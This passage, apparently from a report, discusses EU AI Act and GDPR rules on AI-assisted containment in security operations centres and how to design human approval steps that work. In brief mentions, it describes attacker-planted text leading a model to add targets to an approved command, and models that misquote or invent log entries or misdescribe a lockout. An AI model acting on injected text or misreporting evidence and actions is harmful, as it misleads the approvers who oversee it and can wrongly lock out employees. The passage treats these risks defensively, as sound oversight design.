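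Article 14 requires more than this only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. EU legislators could therefore have required people to decide first for high-risk systems in general, but did not. A high-risk system that contains a threat before a person approves it could comply with Article 14 if a competent person can reverse what it does. A system that waits for approval could still fail to comply if the approver has no way to understand the recommendation.

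Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, especially with systems that give people recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since many analysts in Microsoft's trial knew how often the agent was wrong and still let the planted attack through.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine this duty and find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They think the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. Context matters a great deal in a SOC, because a vendor can put a warning on the screen but the deployer decides how many alerts a tired analyst must clear on a night shift.

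### When a SOC tool is high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having a person approve the model's advice instead of letting the model disable accounts itself. The provider can claim an exemption for narrow tasks, such as preparatory work, unless the system profiles people. The person's role may help to show that the task is narrow.

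Two of the listed uses could matter to a SOC. One is as a safety component in critical infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system falls under this use only if it is a safety component, it serves the management of infrastructure such as electricity, water or critical digital services, and a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity.

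Under Recital 55 of the Act, which narrows this further, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A recital guides how courts and authorities read a law but does not create duties by itself. The Commission's draft takes the same position, and one of its examples is an AI decoy system that identifies and neutralises attacks in real time. A security tool therefore isn't high-risk under this heading just because it acts automatically.

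The word "solely" leaves some doubt in industrial settings. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a collection of examples, excludes from the category a system that monitors a power grid's communication networks for intruders. The Commission notes that the system alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. A tool that could disconnect a grid controller would not fit that description.

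The examples about anomalies in grid data are also hard to reconcile. The Commission includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because this only enriches the operator's decision. A vendor whose product does both would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

The Act also covers systems that monitor or evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work. The draft guidelines count adherence to workplace rules as behaviour and give "employee risk profiling" as an example. A SOC tool that compares the finance manager's sign-ins with her usual pattern might therefore qualify, unless the employer uses it exclusively to protect property and company assets, a use the Commission excludes.

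That exclusion probably covers ordinary containment, but whether it applies depends on how the company uses the data. If the SOC's model gives each employee a risk score and the personnel department starts to consult the scores in appraisals, the purpose is no longer purely protective. The exemption for narrow tasks would not apply either, because the scores profile people.

The European Commission's *Employment*, another collection of examples, includes no security tool. The closest example is a tutoring platform that automatically suspends tutors' accounts for a month when their performance scores fall, and later removes them permanently. The Commission treats this as ending the working relationship. A security lockout has a different purpose and usually a much shorter effect, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that lengthy or frequent suspensions may have effects similar to termination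 for people who work through a platform. That warning could apply to a delivery company whose security software repeatedly locks out the same courier.

A third route into the high-risk category, separate from Annex III, covers certain AI safety components in regulated products that need assessment by an outside body. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that AI for cybersecurity may be in scope under the draft guidance on such products. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a similar reading for wireless devices. A SOC's containment software is not normally part of such a product, but a defence built into a connected device might be.

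| Use of the tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Containing attacks on office accounts and computers, purely to protect the company | Not high-risk |
| Watching a grid's communication networks for intruders, separately from its controls | Not high-risk |
| Stopping grid equipment to prevent physical damage | May be high-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Scoring employees' behaviour for appraisal or discipline | Probably high-risk |
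| Protecting a regulated product from within | May be high-risk, depending on the product rules |

These are readings of draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, and that the guidelines will not be legally binding.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Systems already on the market by the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities that use these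 older systems have until August 2030 to comply. SOC vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and it is unclear whether that alone would count as a significant change.

### Whether a lockout falls under GDPR Article 22

GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. If Article 22 covers the finance manager's lockout, the lockout is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract between her and her employer, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

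The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it harder for an employer to argue that a decision is not solely automated because an analyst clicked to approve it. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score, SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

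The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the agency could treat its score as mere preparation, while the lender might be unable to explain how the agency had reached it. SOC analysts could be in a position similar to the lender's. If they disable every account that the model recommends disabling, the recommendation is arguably the decision, even though the model is technically advisory because it has no permission to act.

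The comparison has limits. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The university SOC's analysts followed their assistant's verdicts much less consistently, and those verdicts were mostly about alerts, not about whether to cut off a person's access. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The judgment concerned a contract with the person scored, and locking an employee's account doesn't normally end or change her contract. A court might not extend SCHUFA to every security alert, but a company that depends on its analysts' independence should be able to show that they sometimes disagree with the assistant.

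Much then depends on whether the lockout affects the employee significantly enough. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Asking the finance manager to sign in again clearly isn't significant enough. Losing an afternoon probably isn't either, even before a filing deadline, because most of the harm falls on the company and she still gets paid. A week without access would be harder to dismiss, as would a shorter lockout that stops a courier from earning or leads straight to a disciplinary case.

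Even where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it doesn't always require human approval before containment. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A system that contains an account before human review could provide all three through a staffed phone line, if the person who answers has the authority to restore the account. If the employer relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71 lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes such a law may serve, but the recital doesn't itself authorise the decision.

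Article 22 of the GDPR offers little protection against failures to contain an attack. If a model wrongly classifies a data theft as harmless, the thief may read everyone's salary records, but the classification hardly counts as a decision about the people in those records. Article 32 is more relevant because it requires security appropriate to the risk. A company that lets its model close alerts without human review and loses personal data as a result might have to justify that choice to a regulator, and human approval of every lockout would not be a defence.

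### Who answers for a containment decision

The duties in GDPR and the AI Act fall mainly on organisations, not on individual analysts. National employment or criminal law may still apply to an individual in a serious case. More often, analysts answer to their employer. It is fair for the employer to expect them to follow the procedure, read the evidence available to them and record an honest reason for their decision, but not to blame them for overlooking a VPN list that nobody gave them.

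A SOC manager controls the conditions in which analysts work: how many cases they get, who is on duty at night, and whether anyone reviews automatic actions. If a manager expects 200 approvals in an eight-hour shift, an analyst who takes no breaks has 2.4 minutes for each. Analysts in Microsoft's trial took longer than that just to classify an email that the agent called malicious. A manager who sets such a workload bears much of the responsibility for any mistake that the analyst had no time to catch.

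The customer is the organisation whose accounts and machines the SOC protects. It usually remains responsible to its employees under GDPR even if an outside company runs the SOC, because it decides why and how they are monitored. It also has to supply facts that outsiders cannot know, such as the dates of the quarterly close. If a tool is high-risk, the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

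A vendor's obligations depend mostly on its contract, at least while its product is outside the high-risk category. It can be held responsible for its accuracy claims, its default settings and any failure to follow the customer's instructions. Its share of responsibility should grow with its control, so Blackpoint, which sets its customers' thresholds, is more responsible for a wrong threshold than a vendor whose customers set their own. Customers should check whether their contracts reflect this, since software contracts often limit what a vendor pays for lost business. A hospital that loses $2 million in an outage may be owed no more than a refund.

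The six-agency guide advises organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. It also explains that accountability is difficult to establish after the fact, because several agents may each contribute part of a decision and fragmented logs can hide which of them went wrong. Naming an approver is a tempting solution because an investigator can then always identify a person who approved the decision.

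Critics object that this person may absorb the blame without having had any real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In a SOC, the person might be a junior analyst who approves a lockout at the end of a night shift, relying on a summary the model wrote and knowing that the manager complains about slow responses. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

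The objection is right about nominal approvers, but it doesn't show that all approval is a sham. An analyst who had the VPN log open, had time to read it and could have refused without penalty made a real decision and can reasonably answer for it. If any of those conditions was missing, whoever designed the work that way should be questioned first. Removing the approver would leave those questions open unless the SOC names someone who answers for the policy that lets the software act alone.

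## What an approval step needs in order to work

Whether an approver makes a real decision depends mostly on how the team builds the approval step, starting with the request the approver receives.

### What the request should contain

Each request should cover one action against one target. In the finance manager's case, the model recommended disabling her account, isolating her laptop and blocking the foreign address. If one button approves all three, an officer who is worried about the account may also take her laptop offline, although there is no sign of malware on it.

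The record below covers only the request to disable her account. In it, the software has already taken the milder steps of ending her old sessions, blocking her from releasing payments, and requiring a physical security key at her next sign-in. The times and costs are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for the finance manager |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Disable one account, identified by its permanent number in the company directory, and revoke its refresh tokens |
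| Evidence for | Sign-ins from two countries at 14:02 and 14:41, with a link to each log entry |
| Evidence against | Both sign-ins came from her registered laptop |
| Not yet checked | The VPN log |
| Business impact | A filing is due at noon tomorrow, and missing it would cost about $150,000 |
| Approver and backup | The duty officer, joined by the deputy after five minutes |
| Authority to refuse | Either of them can refuse without asking anyone |
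| Time to decide | Ten minutes, including a phone call to the manager |
| If nobody answers | The account stays enabled, the milder restrictions continue, and the SOC manager gets a call |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after 15 minutes if the command has not run; the officer reviews any lockout within two hours |
| Undoing the action | The directory administrator on call, who has a phone number that works without a company account |

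The entry for evidence not yet checked may be the most useful, because it shows the officer where to look. If the VPN log shows that the manager connected to the company's foreign server at 14:40, the officer can refuse the containment within a minute. Ordinary software should fill in this entry by running a fixed list of searches for each type of alert and noting which ones failed or did not run. The model can't do this reliably, because a model that overlooked the VPN would also leave it out of the evidence against its recommendation.

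Links to log evidence should open the original log at the relevant line, because a model can misquote or invent log entries, and a pasted excerpt would not reveal the error. The finance department has to supply the business impact.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends that organisations log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. It also says that reviewers need the authority and independence to challenge decisions. The guidance concerns personal data, but both points apply to a SOC. However, if only a refusal requires a written reason, a tired officer can save time by approving, so both decisions should require a one-line reason.

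The log also needs to include requests that analysts refused or never answered. The design in *SENTINEL-RL* records which analyst approved each executed action, but a team that kept only those entries would have no record of these requests.

The default action when nobody answers should depend on how much harm a delay could do. The finance manager's account can stay enabled because the milder restrictions already limit what a thief can do. For the hospital server at night, isolating it at once was the better choice according to the earlier estimate. The team should choose the default in advance and show it on the approver's screen, so that an officer who has to leave the desk knows what will happen.

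The record has one time limit for the approval, because the evidence behind it may be wrong an hour later, and another for the lockout, because it needs a review. When the lockout's limit is reached, a named person gets a reminder, and the lockout is not released automatically.

### Making sure that the approved action is the one that runs

After the officer approves a command, the software has to run exactly that command. A model still working on the case might revise its plan, or text planted by an attacker might lead the model to add a second account. The number of targets can also grow while the command stays the same. If the command names a group such as "finance laptops", the group might contain one machine when the officer reviews it and 40 when the command runs.

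Software outside the model's control can prevent this:

1. It writes out the full command, with the permanent number of each account or machine, and builds the officer's screen from it. The model then cannot describe a lockout as a "session check".
2. When the officer approves, it calculates a hash of the command, which is a short code that changes if any character in the command changes. It then signs the hash together with the officer's identity and the expiry time.
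3. A separate program holds the permission to disable accounts. Before acting, it recalculates the hash and refuses if the hash differs, the approval has expired, or someone has already used it.

The last check stops one approval from authorising a second lockout the following week. Any change to the command, even adding a second account, requires a new request. A team can test this by altering an approved command on a test system and confirming that the program does not run it.

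A hash can show that a command has changed since the officer approved it, but not that the reason for the command no longer holds. For example, a colleague may confirm a moment after the approval that the foreign address belongs to the company's VPN. The program should therefore act within seconds of approval, and the officer needs a way to withdraw the approval before the program acts.

### Explanations that people can check

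The officer may not read the record, even if it is complete. Researchers have tested several ways to make people check advice more carefully, but mostly in fields other than security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so a remedy that works in medicine may not work in a SOC.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to explain an AI's recommendation about a security alert. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, four with each type of explanation. Two senior analysts had checked the right answers beforehand.

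| Format | What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A bar showing the AI's estimated probability | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Combined | A confidence bar, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

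The combined format did significantly better than confidence or written reasons alone, but its lead over the counterfactual format could be due to chance. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and inexperienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically.

The experiment had no group without explanations, and Rajhans does not report separately how people did when the AI was wrong. If most of the advice was right, a format that simply persuaded people to follow it would also raise accuracy. The results may help a team choose between formats, but they don't show that any format reduces over-reliance. Participants took about 20 seconds per alert, which is barely enough time to search a VPN log. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the guidelines drawn from this small sample as preliminary.

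The counterfactual format still suits the finance manager's record. A line such as "if the foreign address were a company VPN server, the recommendation would be to take no action" shows the officer which fact matters most.

How easily an approver can check the advice seems to matter more than how much the software explains. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review of medical decision support that also identified the effort of checking and the way advice is presented as influences on errors. These findings favour a link to one line in a log over a longer paragraph of reasoning. They also fit the university SOC's experience that screenshots made its assistant's reports easier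 to use.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to give the analyst the evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which kinds of evidence were useful in past investigations and selects them for new alerts. It presents evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend a conclusion. The researchers trained it on investigations by simulated analysts because they lacked suitable records from real ones.

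In a test of ContextBuddy, which selects evidence for each alert, 13 people each classified four alerts with all the available evidence and four with only ContextBuddy's selection. Twelve of them had never used an intrusion-detection system. Accuracy rose from 34 of 52 decisions (65%) with all the evidence to 45 of 52 (87%) with the selection, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. The gain was largest on a type of harmless event that looked like an attack. Nobody classified it correctly with all the evidence, but 7 of the 13 did with the selection.

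The experiment is good preliminary evidence that a short, relevant selection helps inexperienced people. It cannot show whether leaving out the recommendation helps, because neither version included one. When participants could switch between the selection and the full evidence, accuracy fell back to 65%, but fatigue may explain some of the drop because that version always came last.

An assistant that bases its selection on past cases could also omit something important. If earlier investigators rarely opened the VPN log, the assistant might leave it out of the finance manager's case. The fixed list of searches would protect against this.

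### Warning people, or asking them to judge first

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which participants decided whether fictional tissue samples showed a disease. The task was easy because participants only had to judge whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind.

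The first experiment involved 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the ten samples, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the 13% and 20% error rates was not statistically significant.

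Even after reading a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, people who used AI were far less accurate than people who worked without it. The warning seemed to help in the second experiment, where people who read it misjudged about 17% of these samples, compared with about 30% for people who did not. In the third, with 243 people, the rates were 32% and 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had no AI misjudged only 4%.

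The university SOC also briefed its analysts on the assistant's limits and data sources before they used it. Banstola and colleagues had no comparison group without the briefing, so it is unclear whether the briefing had any effect. A specific warning based on the team's own results, such as "wrong in 6 of the last 40 VPN cases", might work better than a general one, but none of these experiments tested that.

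Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's has somewhat better support. This is a form of cognitive forcing, psychologists' term for measures that interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in single-decision tasks. But in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

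In a SOC, the officer could read the sign-in records and the results of the fixed searches, choose "contain", "do not contain" or "need more evidence", and only then see the model's recommendation. Busy officers might choose any answer just to see the recommendation, so the team should reserve this step for actions that could do serious harm. A second benefit, which may be as useful as the first, is that the team can compare the officer's answers before and after seeing the recommendation. This shows how often the recommendation changes officers' decisions and, once the team knows what really happened, whether those changes were improvements.

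The record could also tell the officer how likely a theft must be to justify a lockout. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* sets the threshold for escalating an alert like this:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a mistaken lockout costs $150,000 and an uncontained theft $500,000, the officer should disable the account when the chance of theft is above 23%. For the hospital server, where mistaken containment costs $2 million, the threshold is 80%.

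The paper tested its version on a public collection of network traffic, assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9%. With one of the two detection models, lowering the threshold from 50% and correcting the model's probabilities reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The analysts were simulated and applied the rule every time, so the test evaluates the choice of threshold but doesn't show whether a real officer would follow it. The paper describes a study with 40 participants as future work.

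### Testing the step with seeded errors

A team can test whether its own approvers catch mistakes by taking closed cases with known outcomes, attaching a wrong recommendation to each, and putting them in the live queue. It cannot learn how well they do from published results. The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

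The program that holds the permissions must recognise each test and block the containment action even if the officer approves it. The evidence links have to open stored copies of the old logs, or the officer will immediately realise that the request is a test. Someone outside the shift should know about the test and be able to stop it before the officer wakes a senior manager or phones an employee.

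The best seeded errors are mistakes the model has made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. The team should tell analysts that it runs these tests, but not when, and should not use the results to punish individuals. It should also run the tests infrequently, or analysts will think the model is worse than it is.

The tests have to include both false alarms and wrong verdicts of "harmless". In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts seemed more easily swayed by a wrong verdict of "harmless", but Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the two kinds of error. A combined catch rate can also hide poor performance on one kind. If reviewers catch nine of ten wrong lockouts but only one of ten wrong "harmless" verdicts, the combined rate is 50%.

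The test should also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every wrong lockout. Some of the same cases should go to colleagues without a recommendation, for comparison.

Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. Suppose the team then redesigns the request and reviewers catch 14 of the next 20. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 50, so the team can't be confident that the redesign helped. The team would need roughly 90 seeded errors before the change and 90 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 70%. The uncertainty is greater if two analysts handled most of the tests, because the results largely reflect those two people.

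A small test can still justify action if the team decides beforehand what result would count as a warning. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors on average would catch 10 or fewer in a test of 20 only about 5% of the time. A team that needs a catch rate of at least 70% should therefore treat a score of 10 or lower as a warning, without waiting months for a precise figure.

### Rejections, reversals and review times

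Everyday records are easier to collect than test results but harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the model made 196 containment recommendations, of which 88 were wrong. Reviewers who performed like the analysts in the phishing trial would reject about 40 of the wrong ones and 13 of the right ones, or 27% of the total. Reviewers who rejected the same share at random would stop only about 24 of the wrong ones and would reject 29 of the right ones.

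The team can tell these two cases apart by investigating the recommendations it rejected. About 75% of the rejections are correct in the first case and 45% in the second, which is no better than chance. A rejection rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because the model may have become very accurate or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

Reversals, in which someone lifts a containment because it was a mistake, show some of the errors that reviewers let through. A fall in reversals is a sign of improvement only if the team has also checked some containments that nobody complained about. The team should also track the time from containment to release.

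Short review times can be a warning sign, but an officer who opens a link and sees the VPN connection may have good reason to decide in 30 seconds. Rajhans recommends logging which explanations an analyst viewed before acting. A SOC could also record which linked logs the officer opened, and look closely at approvals where the officer opened none. A minimum review time would be less useful, since people can wait it out without reading anything.

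### Rechecking the alerts that nobody had to approve

None of these measurements covers alerts that the model called harmless and the software closed. ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes the same imbalance in automated recruitment, where managers carefully assess the successful candidates but "rubber-stamp" the rejections of those with low scores. In a SOC, attacks that the model mistook for harmless activity would go unnoticed in this way.

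The team should put a sample of the alerts that the model judged harmless back into the ordinary queue without the model's verdict, so that an analyst investigates them from the beginning. The sample should include all such alerts on the most important accounts and machines and a random selection of the rest, because a purely random sample would mostly contain trivial cases.

Suppose the model labels 804 alerts a week harmless, and 40 of them concern administrators, payment staff or servers. Analysts recheck those 40 and a random 20 of the other 764. Over ten weeks, they find two attacks among the 200 randomly chosen alerts, or 1%. Applied to all 7,640 alerts from which the sample was drawn, that rate gives an estimate of about 76 missed attacks, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 9 to 270.

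The estimate is too rough to compare two versions of the model, but finding even two attacks is useful because the team can contain them and search for other closed alerts with the same features. If both involved a foreign VPN, for example, the software should stop closing such alerts until someone finds out why the model got them wrong.

At 15 minutes each, 60 rechecks a week take 15 hours. A team that cannot spare the time should say that it does not know how many attacks the model misses.

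### Workload and manual skills

Reviewers need enough time for all of this. The ICO recommends giving them a manageable caseload but sets no number, so each SOC has to work out its own. If a careful review takes six minutes and an analyst can spend five hours of a shift on reviews, the limit is 50 reviews a day, including seeded cases. With 80 requests a day, the team has to add a second reviewer, send fewer low-value requests or accept that reviewers will skim.

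Average workload figures can hide a shortage of approvers. If 12 requests arrive together during an attack and one officer takes six minutes over each, the last decision comes after 72 minutes, and all but the first exceed a ten-minute limit. The team should test the backup approver under the same conditions, preferably at night, because a deputy who has never used the approval screen is poorly prepared to take over.

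Analysts also need to be able to work without the model. Providers have outages, and a reviewer who can no longer investigate a case without the model cannot judge someone else's investigation. People may also keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, after the AI was switched off, unwarned participants still misjudged 24% of the samples on which it had misled them, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. People who had read the warning misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from the group without AI.

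If a SOC's model habitually dismisses suspicious foreign sign-ins, the analysts may start to do the same. Analysts who have learned the model's mistakes will not notice them on their own, so practice without the model should use old cases with known answers. One afternoon a month might be enough for experienced staff. Junior analysts need more, because the model now handles the routine alerts they used to learn from.

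### What to change when the results are poor

A low catch rate can have several causes. Comparing approvers' decisions with those of colleagues who saw no recommendation is the most useful way to decide what to change first.

| Result | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss seeded errors, and so do colleagues without advice | Missing evidence or lack of skill | Add the missing logs to the request, then train on those cases |
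| Reviewers miss seeded errors that colleagues without advice catch | Over-reliance | Show the evidence first and ask for a judgement before the recommendation |
| Reviewers refuse many correct recommendations | Distrust or weak evidence | Show the model's record on similar cases and link better evidence |
| Officers approve without opening any log | Too many requests or slow links | Cut the number of requests and link directly to the relevant line |
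| Requests often expire | Gaps in the rota | Add a backup or change what happens if nobody answers |
| Mistaken lockouts last for hours | Nobody on duty can reverse them | Give someone on each shift the permission and practise the release |

The team should make one change at a time where it can, and repeat the test afterwards. It should also retest when the vendor replaces the model, because the new model may make mistakes that reviewers have not learned to recognise.

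If the results stay poor, the approval step may do more harm than good. In the earlier cost example, reviewers who rejected 46% of wrong recommendations saved more than their delays and mistakes cost when a false containment cost more than about $1.2 million. If they reject only 10%, that break-even point rises to about $5.6 million, and approval costs more than it saves even on the $2 million hospital server.

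The ICO suggests moving to manual review when an automated process falls below the level the organisation has set, and the same fallback makes sense for containment decisions. The software could apply a narrow restriction that the team has already tested on the server, while an analyst who has not seen the model's verdict investigates and decides whether to isolate it fully.
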